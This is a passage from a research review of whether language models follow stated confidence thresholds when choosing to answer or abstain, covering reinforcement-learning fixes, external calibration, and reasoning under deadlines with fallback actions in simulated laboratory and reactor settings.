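In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) separated the effect of letting models abstain from the effect of stating a threshold. The main models were 12 versions of four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters), taken from different stages of training. They answered short factual questions from the TriviaQA and PopQA datasets. One prompt stated a threshold in Kalai and colleagues' wording. Another added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

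At a threshold of 75%, the extra line raised the models' average abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, even though a higher threshold should make models abstain more. Without the line, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points.

| | No line, no threshold | No line, 50% | No line, 90% | Line, no threshold | Line, 50% | Line, 90% |
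|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 main models | 4% | 24% | 19% | 54% | 93% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7% | 19% | 19% | 42% | 63% | 66% |
| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | 6% | 17% | 14% | 18% | 38% | 41% |

The main models' abstention rate was already 93%, so it could not rise much. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 abstained much less often at first, but their rates rose by only about three percentage points.

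Individual decisions provide a stricter test. If a model abstains on a question at a 50% threshold but answers it at 75%, no fixed estimate of its chance of being right can justify both decisions. Without the extra line, models made this kind of reversal at least once across five thresholds on an average of 13.5% of questions, and one model did so on 40%.

Such reversals were much rarer with the line. A model that estimated its chance of being right at below 50% on almost every question could consistently abstain at all these thresholds. But those estimates would be too low, since better-calibrated ones justified answering 46% of the questions at the 50% threshold.

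### Supplying the probability

A model may break the answering rule because it cannot estimate its chance of being right, or because it does not compare the estimate with the threshold. Moon separated these explanations by supplying the estimate. Moon showed a model its earlier answer, gave a probability that the answer was correct, stated the rule, and asked the model whether to give the answer or abstain. The probabilities ranged from 20% to 95%.

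When the supplied probability is 70%, the model should answer if the threshold is 50% and abstain if it is 90%. At a supplied probability of 40%, it should abstain under both thresholds, and at 95% it should answer under both. Moon measured how much the probability of answering fell when the threshold rose from 50% to 90% in cases where the right decision changes, then subtracted the fall in cases where it does not. A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0.

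The 12 main models averaged 0.037. A model with the right thresholds can score well below 1 if its decisions change gradually around them, but Moon calculated a score of 0.22 for one such gradual response, about six times the observed average.

Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 gave the supplied probability only about as much weight as their own assessment of the answer. OLMo 3 relied mostly on the supplied probability, so its weak response to the threshold is better evidence that it failed to apply the rule.

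The models' average score rose to 0.18 when the prompt contained only the probability and the rule, with no question or answer. Qwen3-14B reached 0.46 even with its own answer in the prompt, but its abstention on real questions barely followed the threshold. A model may therefore be able to apply the rule to a number in the prompt without applying it to its own uncertainty.

Results from such small models may not carry over to frontier models, and the four in Kalai's test did respond to the threshold.

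### Training one model on many thresholds

If models don't follow a stated threshold, developers could train them to. An earlier method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, used GRPO with rewards of 1 for a right answer, −L for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The threshold varied from question to question and appeared in the prompt, but the trained model's behavior didn't change with it.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) traces this failure mainly to GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which can also cancel a token penalty. Suppose half the traces for a question end in wrong answers and the other half abstain. A wrong answer earns −1 at a 50% threshold and −9 at a 90% threshold, while abstaining earns 0 at both. GRPO rescales the rewards to −1 and +1 in both cases, so the training signal is the same. Only groups of traces that include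 all three outcomes (right answers, wrong answers and abstentions) keep some information about the penalty, and these groups were rare.

Their method, RLEC, leaves out the division. This creates another problem, because the penalty grows without limit as the threshold approaches 100%, and questions with high thresholds can dominate training. RLEC therefore multiplies all the rewards for a question by

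(1 − p)^b,

where p is the stated threshold. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change whether answering is better than abstaining. The exponent b rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the penalties are large at first and later become moderate. With b at 1, a right answer earns 1 − p and a wrong one loses p. When the researchers kept b at 1 throughout, the model abstained about equally often at every threshold.

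A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained on 30,000 questions with stated thresholds of up to 90%. When the threshold was raised from 10% to 90%, the model's average abstention rate across eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%, still below the 90% target.

On competition mathematics, the model responded to changes of a single percentage point, and its accuracy generally met the target. But on SimpleQA Verified, it knew only about 5% of the answers, and its average score over all thresholds was worse than it would have got by always abstaining. A 30-billion-parameter version had the same problem.

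Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues had less success with reinforcement learning in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026). They trained Qwen3-14B at thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90%, then tested it at 65% and 85%. The version trained with all three thresholds in its prompts and rewards reduced the share of TriviaQA questions it answered by only two percentage points when the stated threshold rose from 65% to 85%. A version whose reward always used 75% changed by about the same amount.

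Terven and colleagues had also left out the division, so the division cannot explain the weak response. But their rewards were 1 − p for a right answer and −p for a wrong one, which RLEC reaches only at the end of training. These rewards always differ by 1, so if every trace in a group gives an answer, subtracting the average removes all information about the threshold. RLEC also failed when it used these rewards from the start, which is consistent with their result. However, Terven and colleagues trained on only 504 questions, which may have been too few whatever the reward.

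Moon instead trained OLMo 3 7B on examples of when to answer and when to abstain. After training at thresholds of 50% and 90%, the model answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. After training at four thresholds, it answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, as it should, with 64% answered at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%.

Both versions then lost almost all of the caution they had learned when Moon added the instruction "Keep your reply to a few words." At the 75% threshold, the first version went from answering 1% of questions to more than 90%, and the second answered 93%. Developers who rely on a trained threshold, including one trained with RLEC, should therefore test it with many differently worded prompts.

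### Applying the threshold outside the model

A program can apply the rule instead of the model, as in RiskEval, and release an answer only if its estimated chance of being right exceeds the threshold. The program still needs a good estimate of that chance.

Moon obtained a confidence score by asking the model, in a fresh conversation, whether its answer was correct, and reading the probability it gave to each possible reply. Moon then recalibrated these scores on questions with known answers. For example, if answers with a score of 95% were right 60% of the time, the program would treat a score of 95% as 60%.

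| Stated threshold | Answered, with the "I abstain" line | Accuracy of those answers | Answered, with the external threshold | Accuracy of those answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 75% | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 90% | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

The external threshold scored clearly higher at 50%, where it released many more answers worth giving. At 75% the two methods' scores were too close to tell apart, and at 90% both scores were close to that of always abstaining.

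These results used labelled questions from the same two datasets as the test. When Moon recalibrated on TriviaQA and applied the threshold to PopQA, which includes many obscure facts, the program answered 29% of questions at the 75% threshold and scored worse than both always abstaining and the "I abstain" line. When Moon recalibrated on PopQA and applied the threshold to TriviaQA, the program was too cautious but still beat the line at 50%.

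An example shows why the first direction is more dangerous. Suppose answers with a raw score of 90% are right 80% of the time on familiar questions and 50% of the time on obscure ones. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 3, a program calibrated on the familiar questions will predict an average gain of 0.2 points per answer. On the obscure questions, it will instead lose an average of 1 point per answer.

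Terven and colleagues built a separate checker, called a selector, to judge Qwen3-14B's answers. They trained it on 8,000 answers to 2,000 TriviaQA questions, then recalibrated its scores on 500 others. At a threshold of p, a right answer earned 1 − p, a wrong one lost p, and abstaining scored 0. The next table averages the results at thresholds of 65% and 85%.

| Method | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: errors among answers | TriviaQA: score | NQ-Open: answered | NQ-Open: errors among answers | NQ-Open: score |
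|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the prompt, no training | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
| Best version with reinforcement learning | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
| Model's own confidence, recalibrated | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |

The selector had the best score on both datasets, but it still scored below zero on NQ-Open, which was not used to train or calibrate it. At the 85% threshold, which allows an error rate of 15%, it released answers to 4.3% of the NQ-Open questions, and about a third of those answers were wrong.

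Strict grading accounts for part of this shortfall. The grading program required an exact match with a listed answer, and a partial review found valid answers that it had marked wrong. With those grades corrected, the NQ-Open score was −0.004, too close to zero to distinguish from the score for always abstaining.

An external threshold, like a calibrated threshold for early exit, is therefore reliable only for questions similar to the ones used to set it. Recalibration is still essential. At the 75% threshold, the released version of OLMo 3 7B lost 0.89 points per question with uncorrected scores. Recalibrating on 100 labelled questions reduced the loss to 0.04, and recalibrating on 200 produced a small gain.

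Neither training the threshold into a model nor applying it outside the model has a clear advantage in accuracy. He et al. compared RLEC, which trains the threshold in, with RLCR, which trains a model to report its confidence, and applied the answering rule to RLCR's reports. Across all benchmark questions, the external rule scored higher with the 4-billion-parameter model (0.235 against 0.214), and RLEC scored higher with the 30-billion-parameter model (0.261 against 0.236). The external rule has a practical advantage for high-stakes uses, because an operator can inspect the confidence estimate and recalibrate it without retraining the model.

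### Whether a penalty makes a model think longer

These experiments all test whether a model answers, not how long it reasons first. Kumaran and colleagues limited most of their models to three output tokens. Terven and colleagues turned extended thinking off, and Moon limited the main models to 256 tokens. Kalai's study and RiskEval included reasoning models, but they too analyzed decisions and scores rather than reasoning length.

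Thinking for longer can be a better response to a high penalty than abstaining. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and a model has a 70% chance of being right, which 5,000 more tokens would raise to 90%. The expected score is −0.2 for answering now, 0 for abstaining, and 0.6 for answering after more thought, before any deduction for the extra tokens. In the drift-diffusion calculations, longer decisions were also justified when errors carried larger penalties, and people in Tsvilodub and colleagues' experiment took longer over questions with a larger bonus.

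There seems to be little direct evidence on whether a stated penalty has the same effect on a reasoning model. Other changes to a prompt can affect the length of a trace. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that models wrote shorter traces and checked themselves less when the prompt contained a long input. On olympiad-style mathematics problems, the researchers added a sentence to the end of these shorter traces telling the model to check everything again. The models then reasoned for longer and recovered some of the lost accuracy.

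Because surrounding text can have this effect, comparing a prompt that states a penalty with one that doesn't would be a poor test of how stakes affect the model. Researchers should keep the wording the same and change only the penalty, for instance using 1, 9 and 99 for the same questions. They should also take trial answers during each trace to find the questions on which more reasoning improves the chance of being right. If a higher penalty lengthened traces mainly on those questions, the model would be adjusting its stopping threshold to the stakes. If only abstention increased, it would be adjusting only its answering threshold.

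## Reasoning against a deadline

Developers can also directly adjust how much a commercial model thinks. Anthropic's *Effort* lists five levels for its current Claude models, from low to max. The default is high for most of them, but medium for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. OpenAI's levels run from none to max, although GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't accept none. Google's *Gemini thinking* lists three levels for Gemini 4 Argon, with medium as the default.

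According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude decides how much to think at a given level by judging how complex a request is and whether more reasoning would improve the answer, and no level guarantees that it will think at all. OpenAI and Google also describe models that think more about complex tasks than simple ones. None of the guides gives a formula, a confidence threshold or the training rewards behind these choices.

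The guides also don't list the consequences of an error among the things the model considers. In the drift-diffusion calculations, the best threshold depended on both the quality of the evidence and the stakes. Complexity and likely improvement, which the guides do list, relate only to the quality of the evidence. Models may still have learned in training to take more care over, say, a medical question, but the companies do not claim this. OpenAI recommends high effort for "high-value tasks", but this advice is for the developer who picks the level.

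A developer who wants more thought at higher stakes therefore has to set the effort level accordingly. On some models, Anthropic lets developers change the level from one message to the next, so an agent could use low effort for routine steps and high effort before it deletes a database. Changing the level may matter most late in a conversation, because Claude tends to think less per request as a conversation grows. On Fable 5.2, however, max effort, the top level, is slower and more expensive than the level below it, often for only a small gain.

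These settings make answers faster or slower on average, but they do not guarantee an answer by a particular time. A token limit also does not make the model plan ahead. Google says Gemini's limit cuts the response off without changing how the model allocates its thinking.

### A laboratory decision with a known best action

Some uses of a reasoning model have a fixed deadline, after which an answer is worthless. In an automated laboratory, for example, a chemical reaction may have to stop after 35 seconds whether or not the model has finished thinking. If the answer is late, the system carries out a preset action called a fallback. In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) measured the value of reasoning under these conditions.

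They simulated two processes, the drawing of optical fibre and the synthesis of quantum dots, which are tiny semiconductor particles. The model sees one, three or five noisy measurements of a sample and decides whether to accept or reject it. Accepting a good sample earns 1 point, accepting a bad one loses 1, and rejecting earns nothing. Removing the sample costs 0.0001 points either way. If p is the probability that the sample is good, the expected values are

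accept: 2p − 1 − 0.0001

reject: −0.0001.

The best action is therefore to accept whenever p is above 50%, the same threshold as for answering a question when a mistake loses 1 point.

The simulation has 42 equally likely hidden states, so a short program can calculate p exactly with Bayes' rule and make these decisions perfectly without a language model. Barazandeh and colleagues used the task because they could score every answer exactly, and they do not suggest that a model should replace the calculation.

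In one example with a 2.1-second deadline, the first measurement put the sample's quality at 0.93, well above the 0.8 needed for a good sample, and p was 99.98%. Without thinking, Haiku 5.5 rejected the sample after 0.9 seconds. With thinking, it accepted the sample after 3.7 seconds, which was too late, so the system used its fallback and rejected a good sample. In a separate run with a 60-second deadline, Haiku accepted after 5.2 seconds and earned the point.

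### What thinking added

The first experiment ignored arrival times and measured decision regret, the difference in expected value between the best action and the model's choice. On 1,200 decisions, low-effort thinking reduced Haiku's average regret from 0.268 to 0.057. Medium and high effort brought no detectable further gain, and the confidence intervals allow a change of only about 0.02 in either direction. With high effort, the slowest 1% of answers took at least 14.2 seconds, up from 8.6.

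Part of the gain from thinking came from taking into account that time had run out. In this experiment, the model could also request to continue working on the sample, although the stated durations left no time for that. Without thinking, regret was 0.268, of which 0.189 came from requests to continue when accepting was the best choice. Thinking reduced this part to 0.043.

Thinking added only about a fortieth of a cent to the cost of each decision. If a good sample is worth even one dollar, the cost of tokens hardly matters, and time is the scarce resource.

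The next experiment enforced deadlines and allowed only two answers, accept or reject. On 600 new decisions, 98.8% of Haiku's direct answers arrived within 2.1 seconds, compared with 54.5% of its answers with thinking. The table also includes Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger model. The last two columns show how many points per decision thinking added after the fallback replaced late answers.

| Model | Regret without thinking | Regret with thinking | Advantage of thinking at 2.1 seconds | Advantage of thinking at 60 seconds |
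|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 0.268 | 0.057 | +0.005 | +0.123 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 0.062 | 0.047 | −0.010 | +0.005 |

The short deadline removed nearly all the benefit of thinking for Haiku. Barazandeh and colleagues did not detect any reduction in Sonnet's regret from thinking, or any effect of the deadline, though effects of a few hundredths of a point remain possible. Sonnet decided almost as well without thinking as Haiku did with it, so Sonnet may have had little to gain.

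In these results, the clock started when the program sent the request. In another version, it started when the measurement became available, and the program used most of the time preparing and spacing requests. At least 96.5% of answers then missed the 2.1-second deadline, with or without thinking. A designer who measures only the model's response time could therefore overestimate how much time the model has for thinking.

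### Why the late answers were worth more

A natural way to estimate the benefit of thinking under a deadline is to multiply the share of answers that arrive on time by the average value of an answer. Here, value means the expected gain over the fallback, so an answer that agrees with the fallback has no value.

Barazandeh and colleagues give an example in which this goes wrong. Half of the answers arrive on time, and the average answer gains 0.2, so the estimate is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. But if the on-time answers gain 0.05 and the late ones 0.35, thinking delivers only 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, a quarter of the estimate. When every answer is valid, the overestimate is

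share on time × share late × (average value of late answers − average value of on-time answers),

which here is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.075. The estimate is correct only if late and on-time answers are worth the same on average, or if all the answers fall into one group.

To measure the difference, the researchers collected one direct answer and one answer with thinking from Haiku for each of 1,200 new decisions. The prompt allowed 60 seconds, and the researchers checked afterward which answers would have met shorter deadlines. With a deadline of 2.1 seconds, 45% of the answers with thinking would have been on time. Those answers were worth 0.051 on average, while the late ones were worth 0.251.

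| Thinking tokens | Number of answers | Average gain over rejecting | Share within 2.1 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 540 | 0.049 | 96.7% |
| 1 to 150 | 206 | 0.015 | 10.2% |
| 151 to 400 | 306 | 0.278 | 0% |
| More than 400 | 148 | 0.526 | 0% |

Haiku gave nearly all its on-time answers on decisions where it had not used its option to think. Multiplying the two averages gives an estimate of 0.073 per decision, but the actual value of thinking was 0.023. Even when the researchers calculated the estimate separately for similar decisions, it was about twice the actual value. The usual calculation also overstated the advantage of thinking in a repeat on 300 new decisions. In the main run, direct answers did better than thinking at 2.1 seconds, but this ranking did not hold up in the repeat.

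The results do not show that extra tokens caused the higher gains, since harder decisions may both take longer and offer more to gain. The fallback also contributed because it rejected the sample, so only an acceptance could add value. With thinking, Haiku took a median of 4.6 seconds to accept and 2.0 seconds to reject.

In a smaller comparison, hard decisions slowed some stronger models even more. A decision counted as hard if two simple rules based on the quality readings both chose the wrong action. Opus 5.5's median response time rose from 2.8 seconds on easy decisions to 7.8 seconds on hard ones, and Fable 5.1's rose from 1.3 to 10.2 seconds. Opus chose the best action on 88% of the hard decisions, compared with 17 to 28% for Haiku and Sonnet without thinking. With a 2.1-second deadline, though, no model earned more than 0.044 points per hard decision, about a tenth of what the exact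 calculation would have.

The best model depended on the deadline as well as on accuracy. On an equal mix of easy, intermediate and hard decisions, Sonnet without thinking did best with a deadline of 2.1 seconds, while an accelerated version of Opus did best with deadlines of 4 seconds or more.

### A busy server

Response time also depends on what else the server is doing. Barazandeh and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on one graphics processor with a 45-second deadline and sent it either 8 or 56 requests at once.

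| | 8 requests | 56 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with thinking on time | 79.2% | 1.4% |
| Average arrival time with thinking | 39 seconds | 87 seconds |
| Speed of each answer, tokens per second | 36 | 17 |
| Total server output, tokens per second | 140 | 438 |
| Direct answers on time | 100% | 100% |

The number of simultaneous requests rose from 8 to 56, but the server's total output only tripled, so each answer came more slowly. The longest answer that could finish within 45 seconds fell from about 1,500 tokens to about 600. Answers with thinking averaged 1,430 tokens, and only one of the 72 scored answers arrived on time.

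If many instruments raise an alarm together, a laboratory could send 56 requests at the same instant, and a model that met its deadline in testing could then miss it. Such bursts might be rare. In an earlier test, 56 simulated laboratories working at their own pace, with the model's thinking turned off, did not fully load the processor.

### Harmless and harmful fallbacks

These experiments did not vary the stakes or a confidence threshold, but they suggest that a higher threshold would delay some answers, especially those that need the most thought. More answers would then miss the deadline, and the system would use its fallback instead. Unlike a choice to abstain, the fallback runs even if the model is close to a confident answer. The value of a higher threshold therefore depends on what the fallback does.

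Rejecting a sample is fairly harmless, although a real laboratory would lose materials and instrument time. Barazandeh and colleagues also scored the same Haiku answers with an unsafe fallback, in which the system accepted the sample if an answer was late. At 2.1 seconds in the main run, thinking scored 0.025 points lower than answering directly when the fallback was rejection, and 0.222 points lower when it was acceptance. In the repeat, thinking scored 0.025 points higher with rejection and 0.265 points lower with acceptance.

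Changing the fallback also meant that only a rejection could improve on it, and rejections tended to arrive sooner. Multiplying the averages now understated the advantage of thinking at 4 and 6 seconds. A designer therefore has to measure value against the fallback the system will use.

In other systems, delay itself causes the damage. Suppose a model supervises a chemical reactor that is getting hotter. The model can answer now with an 80% chance of being right, or think longer and be right 95% of the time, with a 60% chance of finishing before the deadline. A right answer earns 1 point. A late answer earns 0 if there is a harmless fallback, such as an automatic shutdown, and loses 5 points if the reactor keeps heating. In the last column, the system keeps the quick answer and uses it in place of the fallback if the longer reasoning is late.

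| Points lost for a wrong answer | Value of the fallback | Answer now | Think longer | Think longer, with the quick answer in reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +0.60 | +0.54 | +0.78 |
| 9 | 0 | −1.00 | +0.30 | −0.10 |
| 9 | −5 | −1.00 | −1.70 | −0.10 |

Raising the penalty from 1 to 9 makes thinking longer better than answering now if the system can fall back on the shutdown. Without the shutdown, a penalty of 9 makes answering now better, because a late answer is so harmful. Keeping the quick answer in reserve helps when it is better than the fallback. When the fallback is harmless and the penalty is high, a doubtful quick answer is worse than the shutdown, so the system should discard that answer.

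Barazandeh and colleagues tested a reserve of this kind by requesting two answers at once, one direct and one with thinking. On recorded answers, this earned 0.008 more points per decision than the better single mode, averaged over five deadlines, and cost 1.78 times as much as thinking alone. The gain was largest at the 2.1-second and 4-second deadlines, but a live test at both was inconclusive.

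The reactor example also assumes that every answer is equally likely to be late. In the Haiku data, the answers that gained most from thinking were the ones that missed the deadline. The same pattern here would make longer thinking less attractive than it appears in the table. If the damage grows with every second, there is also a case for lowering the confidence threshold as time passes.

Without the shutdown or a reserve, thinking longer is better than answering now only if the chance of finishing on time is above about 73%. The Qwen server was above that level with 8 requests, when 79.2% of answers were on time, but far below it with 56. In such a system, an evidence threshold that is right on a quiet day could be dangerously high during an emergency, when many requests arrive together.
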